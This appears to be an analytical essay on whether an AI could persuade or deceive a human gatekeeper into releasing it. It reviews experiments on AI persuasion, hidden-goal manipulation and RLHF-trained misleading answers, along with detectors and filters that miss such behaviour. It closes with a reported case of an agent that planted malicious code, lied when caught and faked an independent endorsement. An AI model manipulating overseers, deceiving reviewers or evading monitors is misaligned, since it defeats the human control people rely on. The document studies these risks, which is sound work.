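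The remaining check, on goodwill, usually depends on reputation. Sperber and colleagues point out that misleading people you keep dealing with can hurt you in the long run. But an AI that needs to be released only once may lose nothing if its reputation suffers afterwards. Gatekeepers would also have trouble learning from experience, because they might not get a second chance after wrongly trusting a superintelligence. Harkness (2020) describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting people were also the best at telling whom to trust. Her explanation is that people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes being let down.

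Mercier accepts that the checks people apply to what they are told evolved for a different environment, but doubts that the mismatch is dramatic. He compares it with diet, where food companies have made high-calorie food cheap and tempting, yet even most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they need. The comparison works well for errors that build up slowly and that people can correct, but less well when one mistake may be permanent. The evolutionary argument has a similar weakness, because it requires only that listeners benefit on average, which leaves room for rare disasters.

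People may be especially easy to manipulate when a choice seems minor. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts Mercier's point that someone who picks a toothpaste because of its place on the shelf isn't gullible, since the brands are nearly identical and the choice hardly matters to them. But it adds that this creates opportunities for manipulation. A gatekeeper who sees each extra permission as no more important than a toothpaste brand could be manipulated in the same way.

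The difference between mass messages and conversations may be the most serious problem with using Mercier's evidence to show that a gatekeeper will refuse. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people are stubborn mainly when strangers bombard them with claims and they can't argue back. He thinks they are much more willing to change their minds in conversation, where strong arguments can produce the most dramatic changes. His defence is that people change their minds when they should. But in Trouche and colleagues' first experiment, the wrong arguments came from participants who had made an honest mistake. People who see through those arguments may do much worse against one that a clever speaker has designed to mislead them.

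## Experiments on open persuasion by AI

Researchers have recently tested AIs that talk to one person at a time and are instructed to change that person's mind. Such an AI is more like the speaker a gatekeeper would face than a campaign advertisement or a mistaken fellow student is. The persuasion in these experiments is open, meaning the person can see which side the AI is arguing for, though some of its arguments may be false.

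### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of skilled human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments, in which the AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner, and rated it again. Software picked an AI or a human partner at random and didn't reveal which. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The effect of persuasion is the difference between the persuaded group's final ratings and the control group's, after adjusting for initial ratings. Participants could leave after two turns, but the typical conversation lasted six turns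 and 14 minutes.

The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Some were random laypeople from an online research panel, and others had won a four-round persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had competed at world championship level. They chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. The median canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations.

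The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, were more persuasive than all the human groups. Their lead was 8.2 percentage points over random laypeople, 4.6 over elite debaters and 5.9 over professional canvassers. The lead over debaters was 6.0 points when they were compared only with the AI in their own experiment. Across the first two experiments, AI moved people by an average of 13.9 points.

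Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each of the 318 humans was, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI's. The elite debaters held only about 18 conversations each, too few to measure one person precisely, so the study might have missed a rare human who could match the AI. But if such people were common, even just among debating champions, the study would probably have found some.

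Part of the AI's large effect comes from the setting. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, whereas in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments personal contact shifted general-election votes by only about half a point. The canvassers' effect was larger because participants were paid to sit through a long conversation, the topics were policies instead of familiar parties, and the researchers measured opinions straight afterwards. A gatekeeper whose job is to read and answer everything a system types is also paid to stay in the conversation, and in that respect is more like these participants than a voter on the doorstep.

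The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. However, they had little at stake, since they could lose at most the £1 they had just received.

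### The volume of claims

Before the second experiment, the debaters got a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have typed at important moments. The researchers also slowed some of the AI systems down and shortened their messages to match the debaters'.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
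|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI's advantage apparently had to do with how much it could write and how fast.

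Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends mainly on the number of checkable factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

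This evidence is good but indirect, because the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own. Someone who receives 300 words in under a second also has less time to think of objections than someone who waits a minute and a half for 55 words. More claims could persuade in several ways. Each might add a little, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility would worry a gatekeeper most, since an unsafe system can write as long a list as a safe one.

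*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, gave the AI different instructions and reached a similar conclusion. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and each model received one of eight strategies at random. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Strategies from the psychology of persuasion mostly did less well. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did drawing out the listener's experiences (deep canvassing). Each extra claim a model made was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

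GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were also more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, by 41% and 52% respectively. This supports Mercier's view that people are more open to argument when they can argue back.

The 2025 study also trained AI to persuade. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained less than one point. Larger models were also more persuasive, though differences in training often mattered more than size. A superintelligence could presumably predict a gatekeeper's reactions far better than this second model, but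 the experiment doesn't show how much more persuasive that would make it.

Studies disagree about why AI is persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advantage was partly associated with its use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally". In the 2026 comparison with experts, AI used fewer of these words than the humans did and was still more persuasive. Confident language may therefore help in some settings, but it isn't necessary.

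### Personal information

Critics of confinement often imagine an AI that learns its gatekeeper's weaknesses and tailors its case to them. The first well-known experiment on tailoring seemed to support this concern. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, arranged short online debates on questions such as whether the US should keep the penny. Each participant argued an assigned side against a human or GPT-4, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

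When GPT-4 had that information, its odds of increasing the participant's agreement were 81.7% higher than those of a human opponent without it. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. The final version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), has 900 participants and almost the same result, 81.2%. In that version, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

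An 81% rise in odds is smaller than an 81% rise in probability. It takes a 30% chance to about 44%, not 54%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%.

The larger 2025 study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found a much smaller effect from personalisation. It tested three kinds, including giving the AI the participant's explanation of their view and training models on demographic and political details. On average these added 0.43 points, and none added more than one point. Personal data therefore has little influence compared with the number of claims the AI makes, at least when it talks to a stranger for ten minutes.

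A gatekeeper who talks to the same system for a year would reveal far more than a survey does. The system would learn which arguments had worked on this person before, which may help it persuade them more than knowing their age and politics would. The experiments neither confirm nor rule this out, but they are evidence against the idea that today's AI can use a few personal facts to find someone's hidden psychological weakness.

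### How long the effect lasts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on subjects where campaigns usually struggle to persuade voters: the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a candidate or a side. The AI moved people towards candidates they had liked less, and by more than political advertisements typically do. According to a summary of the paper, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

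Participants in these election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). So a warning doesn't stop persuasion, even on questions where people have already picked a side. But being warned is a weaker defence than resolving to refuse, and participants were free to change their minds if they liked what they heard.

The 2025 study of British adults found similar durability, with between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remaining after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their comparison with experts, in most cases about ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 answered the policy questions again. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also become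 undetectable after four or five months.

The small effect that remained after ten months suggests that people hadn't just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The fading helps a gatekeeper only if some time passes between the conversation and the decision. A gatekeeper who can type the release command at the end of the conversation decides when the effect is strongest. If they resembled these participants, most of the effect would be gone after several months away from the system. But the system could undo the benefit of waiting by talking to the gatekeeper again, and the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

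### Whether the truth has an advantage

If volume persuades, accuracy may not matter much, and the gatekeeper may struggle to tell good arguments from bad ones. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments support that worry. They found a correlation of 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

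The most persuasive systems in the 2025 study were often less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when its instructions emphasised facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, though it also told only slightly more falsehoods. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce 25 claims in ten minutes runs out of true ones.

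Quizzes allow a cleaner test because each question has a right answer. Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. Some quiz takers faced a human persuader, who was paid for talking them into an assigned answer that was right about half the time. Others faced Claude 3.5 Sonnet or worked alone. Everyone with a partner knew that the partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

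| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for a wrong answer. Relative to the number of answers it could change, Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Out of 100 questions, people on their own would have got about 30 wrong, and Claude's truthful arguments corrected 12 of those, or two in five. Its false arguments led people to get wrong 15 of the 70 they would have got right, or about one in five. The truth may have had this advantage because people were already sure of many of the right answers. A gatekeeper judging a superintelligence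 has much less knowledge of that kind to rely on.

The quiz takers also got better at resisting Claude's wrong answers, accepting them about 1.6 percentage points less often with each further question. The decline for its right answers was too small to be statistically significant. After someone had stayed confident in a right answer that Claude was arguing against, their agreement with Claude on later questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Staying confident against a human persuader made no clear difference to later agreement. So people can learn to distrust an AI within ten questions if they already know some of the answers. An unsafe AI could avoid this distrust by being right about everything the gatekeeper can check, for as long as it needed to.

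Conspiracy theories provide the most direct comparison of true and false arguments. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that dialogues with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in many of them, including the theory that the moon landings were fake. An AI that argued just as well for the conspiracies might have been equally successful, so this result alone doesn't show, as one might hope, that the arguments worked because they were true.

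Costello and colleagues tested that in four later experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, then talked with an AI that argued for or against it. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories as false. If the AI had deceived a participant, the researchers told them afterwards and had the AI correct its false claims.

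| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the conspiracy | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims for the conspiracy that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
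| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the AI increased belief about as much as it reduced it, so on average people had no protection. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, even though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's.

Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The pattern recurred in the final experiment. This difference matters because releasing a dangerous system should require a large change of mind, but 7% is still thousands of times the failure rate that a gatekeeper facing 500 conversations could tolerate.

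Telling GPT-4o to argue accurately cut its ability to promote conspiracies by roughly two-thirds but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy, it made no case for the theory, and often argued against it after setting out the facts. GPT-5.2 did the same without being told to argue accurately. In most of the conversations where it was told to promote a conspiracy, it argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

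An honest AI can therefore favour the truth even when its audience can't. This helps people who already know that their AI will follow the instruction, but not a gatekeeper who is trying to find out whether a system is honest. Even a willing system can obey only as far as it knows the facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) noted that in the election experiments the AI's facts were less reliable when it supported right-wing positions, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

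Checking each claim would not be enough either, because a gatekeeper with a perfect fact-checker could approve every sentence of an argument and still end up believing something false. Even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in conspiracies, by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments. The AI picked suggestive facts, left out their context and let people draw the wrong conclusion.

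Corrections worked well when they came immediately. In the first experiment they lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people more sceptical than at the start. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with the standard GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction. The AI writing each correction was assigned to rebut that specific conversation.

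### From a change of opinion to an action

A gatekeeper does harm by acting, and people's opinions are a poor guide to how they will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions under their own names, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

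The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Emphasising facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2, and asking for small commitments before larger ones added 20.6. A mixture of all the strategies did best, adding 23.7.

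The claim that opinion and action are unrelated should be treated with some caution, because the correlations come from only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. But the ranking of the strategies is a reason not to assume that whatever changes a gatekeeper's opinion will also get them to open the box, or that a gatekeeper whose opinion hasn't changed is safe.

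The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did. A gatekeeper who privately thinks the AI deserves its freedom, as Yudkowsky did in 1999, might therefore need very little persuading to act on that view.

People are sometimes more careful about acting on a belief than about holding it. In the last of their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. After an AI argued against the conspiracy, the share of people willing to post in favour of the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for a conspiracy, each raised that share by only about 9 points, and both increases fell just short of statistical significance. Fear of looking foolish may have held people back. If so, it would be some help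 to a gatekeeper whose colleagues will see the decision.

None of these actions resembles releasing a dangerous AI. Signing a petition takes a minute and commits the signer to almost nothing. The participants had no authority they could use to hurt anyone, and nobody had told them to resist or given them a reason to think that agreeing was dangerous. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, participants did lose money when a false argument convinced them, and many were still convinced. The quiz is a fair, small-scale test of discrimination between true and false arguments. None of these experiments tested refusal, which would require paying people to keep to an answer whatever they came to believe.

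For the same reason, a 14-point shift is not a 14% chance of release. Imagine 1,000 gatekeepers who each rate the case for release at 5 out of 100 and will act only if their rating passes 90. If an AI moves every one of them up by 14 points, they end at 19 and there are no releases. If it moves 147 of them to 100 and leaves the others at 5, the average shift is also about 14 points, but there are 147 releases. The averages in these experiments aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. The spread of individual changes gives slightly more information, and it falls between them, with most people moving modestly and a few moving a long way.

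Those few started out unsure, and they had no duty to stay that way. The AI-box games, despite their faults, come closer to testing whether a person with a firm rule and a strong reason for it would ever be among those few.

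## Experiments in which an AI misleads people

Unlike the AIs in the experiments on open persuasion, an unsafe system that wanted to be released would have good reason to hide its aim. Researchers have tested this situation by giving an AI a goal that the people talking to it didn't know about. They have also found that an AI can mislead people even when nobody has asked it to, because its training rewarded answers that looked right.

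### Secret goals in policy, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose definitions of manipulation appear earlier, ran the largest of these experiments. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example by rating a policy, dividing an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or choosing between two food supplements.

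About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one option. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one option. Half of this group chatted with a version given only that goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent information. The other half chatted with a version told to use specific manipulative tactics.

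Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided what to do with a small bonus. They could donate some of it to a campaign group, invest it according to the plan they had just made, or spend some of it on a trial of their chosen supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a secret goal | AI also told to manipulate |
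|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The figures for changing sides or preferences cover only people who initially opposed the option that the cards or the AI promoted. A move from 49 to 51 counted as a change of side, so some of these changes were small.

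The AI had its largest effect in finance, where it nearly doubled the share of people who changed their preferred fund. Finance was also the only domain with a statistically significant effect on money decisions. But the participants were betting on a plan they had settled on themselves, so the AI may have made them more confident in the plan without making them more willing to do what it said. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may also have helped people understand the technical details better than cards could, in which case part of the effect came from ordinary teaching.

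In the health domain, the AI that had only a secret goal did no better than the cards, and it was worse than them at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way. Participants found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable in this domain, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical subjects. The cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

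The results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. A developer who finds an AI harmless in health conversations with British volunteers has therefore learned little about how it would affect an Indian investor, and probably even less about how it would affect a gatekeeper.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

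Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative behaviour, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. They found at least one in 30.3% of the AI's messages when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the secret goal. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about policy almost equally often.

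Some of these behaviours may put people off. People tended to change their beliefs less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged an opposing group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations are weak evidence about causes. The AI might, for example, have appealed to fear more often when someone was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, and the model that labelled the messages agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set of difficult cases.

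Instructions to manipulate did make the AI significantly better at changing people's minds in health and at strengthening existing preferences in finance. The researchers didn't count manipulative behaviour in those domains, so it is unclear whether manipulative tactics caused the improvement.

In the policy conversations, the AI with only a secret goal and the one with instructions to manipulate were about equally effective. A scan for signs of manipulation, which a gatekeeper's colleagues might use to spot an unsafe system, would have flagged one more than three times as often as the other. The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated, on a five-point scale, how far the AI's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. In policy, the average was 3.64 for the AI with only a secret goal and 3.50 for the one with instructions to manipulate. In finance,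 where the AI changed the most minds, the averages were 3.80 and 3.82.

### Advice that serves a hidden interest

In finance or policy, reasonable people can disagree about the best choice, so a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) used scenarios in which some options were clearly better for the participant. The 233 participants discussed either financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. One group talked to a neutral AI that aimed to benefit them, another to an AI that secretly promoted a worse option, and a third to an AI that did the same but also had a set of established psychological tactics.

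The secret aim greatly raised people's odds of rating the promoted option above the best one. With the plain manipulative AI, those odds were 5.24 times as high as with the neutral one in financial decisions, and 5.52 times as high in emotional decisions. Multiplying the odds by 5.52 would turn a 10% chance into about 38%.

An earlier version of the paper also reports how often people's financial preferences shifted towards a harmful option. In its abstract, the rate was 62.3% with the manipulative AI and 35.8% with the neutral one; in its results section, the rates were 61.4% and 28.3%. More than a quarter of people moved towards a harmful option even when the AI was trying to help them. The manipulative AI raised the rate by roughly 27 to 33 percentage points.

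The psychological tactics gave the AI no clear overall advantage, much as in the DeepMind policy conversations. To mislead people, an AI may need only a goal and an ordinary ability to hold a conversation. A gatekeeper may therefore be at risk even from a system without special training in manipulation. But the decisions were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly and had little reason to think hard.

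Later work has moved towards the everyday questions people ask chatbots. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) covers careers, money, privacy, health and relationships, and compares an AI that secretly serves its owner with one that secretly aims to help the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that exposes manipulation during a conversation. It reports that hidden incentives can produce measurable short-term changes in belief in everyday conversations.

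An AI can also mislead by controlling the evidence. *The Illusion of Choice* tested AI systems that base their answers on documents they look up. The researchers planted misleading documents and told the AI to slant its presentation of what it found. Every decision had a known right answer, and the manipulation reduced people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. When AI agents made the decisions instead, the agents' accuracy fell by up to 28 points. A gatekeeper who handed the decision to another AI might do better, but that AI would also be vulnerable.

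However, people don't always follow a chatbot's advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. The researchers promised that the study involved no deception and that they would carry out the winner's decision. Neither kind of advice changed how people divided the money. The task differed too much from those in the other experiments for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that talking to an AI has little effect unless the AI is pushing for a particular choice.

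### A week with an undisclosed AI

Most of these conversations lasted minutes, whereas a gatekeeper might talk to a system for months. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, ran a seven-day experiment to test whether an AI could do the trust-building part of an online romance scam. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to message each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI. The conversations were platonic, and the researchers monitored them for signs of distress.

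By the end, the 22 participants who finished the study trusted the AI more than the human on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007) and had sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partner with 18% (about four).

With so few people, the gap in compliance is uncertain. If ten people agreed to the AI's request and four to the human's, a standard paired test would give a p-value between about 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many agreed to both. It would be below the usual 0.05 threshold only if everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's.

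The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some participants may have found a productivity app more useful. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their job. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and are often desperate, because criminal gangs force them to do the work. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI is better at this than an experienced human criminal.

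Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end, reportedly because of the time involved or a lack of interest. The results cover only the people who stayed, so they don't account for one of the best defences a person has, which is ending the conversation. Many gatekeepers would also have to stay, though, and couldn't use that defence.

Some participants suspected that the AI partner wasn't human. One asked it directly, accepted its denial and became more convinced that it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. A gatekeeper could likewise find innocent explanations for the strange answers of a system that is hiding its aims, and recognise the problem too late.

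Automatic filters did no better. The researchers tested three commercial moderation tools on 250 artificial week-long scam conversations. One tool, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a separate set of tax scams, but none of the tools correctly identified any of the trust-building conversations. This is partly because the conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, and each friendly message was harmless by itself.

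### Training that rewards looking right

The AIs in these experiments misled people because researchers had told them to. Critics of confinement also worry that an AI could learn to mislead its judges without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training chatbots. People judge samples of a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the chatbot until the second model rates its answers highly. The training therefore rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are correct.

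The researchers applied this method to two small models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to learn from, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people made in a pilot study.

Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

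| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. If a gatekeeper judging 70 unsafe systems made errors at the rates in the first row, the number wrongly released would rise from about 29 to about 46.

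The evaluators took the task seriously. They earned more for correct judgements, used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. In each version of the experiment, at least 71% of them made more errors with the trained model than with the original. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and more convincing false evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests while failing many others. In one case its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

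When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from the imperfect reward. Robin Hanson's proposal to breed safe AIs by repeatedly selecting those that people judge "moral" has the same weakness, since it would also favour systems that are merely good at seeming moral.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on their model. A similar, earlier detector had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that training has unintentionally made more convincing.

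These models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than today's, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest. The time limits also matter, because the correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of people who had as long as they wanted. Giving a gatekeeper more time might therefore prevent many of the errors on questions of that kind. It would help less with questions that no group of people could answer, however long they had.

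### What people knew and what they could lose

| Study | What participants knew | What they could lose | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | They were talking to an AI, but its goal was secret | A small bonus | Changes of view and willingness to act on them |
| Sabour and colleagues | They were talking to an AI, but its goal was secret | Nothing real | Discrimination between better and worse options |
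| Gressel and colleagues | They believed both partners were human | A little time and space on a phone | Compliance with a harmless request |
| Wen and colleagues | The answers might be wrong | Part of their pay | Discrimination between right and wrong answers |

Most participants had no reason to be on their guard, while a gatekeeper would know from the start that the system might be hostile. This advantage makes the results from the experiments with secret goals a poor guide to how often a gatekeeper would be fooled. Participants in the DeepMind policy studies also couldn't leave the browser window to look anything up. A gatekeeper could have reference works, colleagues and much more time.

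The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were closer to gatekeepers in this respect, because their whole job was to look for mistakes. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs and about two-thirds of the wrong reading answers after the model's training. Evidently, knowing that an answer may be wrong isn't enough if the judge can't find the error in the time available. But nobody had warned the evaluators that the training might have made errors harder to see. Such a warning might have led them to reject more answers, including correct ones.

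None of the experiments measures the effect of hiding the AI's goal. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them the goal. People who knew it might discount everything the AI said, but the experiments on open persuasion show that people can know which side an AI is arguing for and still move towards that side.

The stakes in these experiments are low because researchers can't ethically let an AI talk volunteers into serious harm. The worst outcome is usually a lost bonus or an unwanted app. People might be more careful when a mistake could be catastrophic, but they might also come under much more pressure, because a system that could cure a disease has more to offer than a productivity app.

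The app request is the closest to the refusal task, since participants could say no without giving a reason, and about 12 of the 22 said no to the AI. But nobody had told them to refuse, and the same was true of the people who signed petitions. A secret goal helps the AI most against a gatekeeper who is willing to release a system they believe is safe, and helps little against one who refuses every request.

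## Real cases of people deceived, attached or pressured

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive people who had not volunteered for an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what advanced AI systems can do, was testing the agent at the time. Volunteers in an experiment can lose a bonus or a little time, but these people's approval could have spread malicious software to other people's computers.

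### An open-source maintainer refuses

The agent's task was to break into a simulated computer network. It wrongly came to believe that a real, small open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was connected to its target. Anyone could read the project's code and propose changes, but its maintainer decided which to accept. The agent proposed a change with malicious code hidden in it.

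Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the hidden code and posted a warning. The agent denied the charge, edited its earlier work to look harmless, and used a second false identity, supposedly an engineer in Germany, to vouch for the change. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of AISI's technical report, including a summary of the agent's reasoning. According to the excerpt, the agent timed the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

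Demir had been arguing with an agent that ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and he told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone (story carried by NDTV as *AI Agent Lied To A Student*). According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude, another Anthropic model, to help evaluate it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change.

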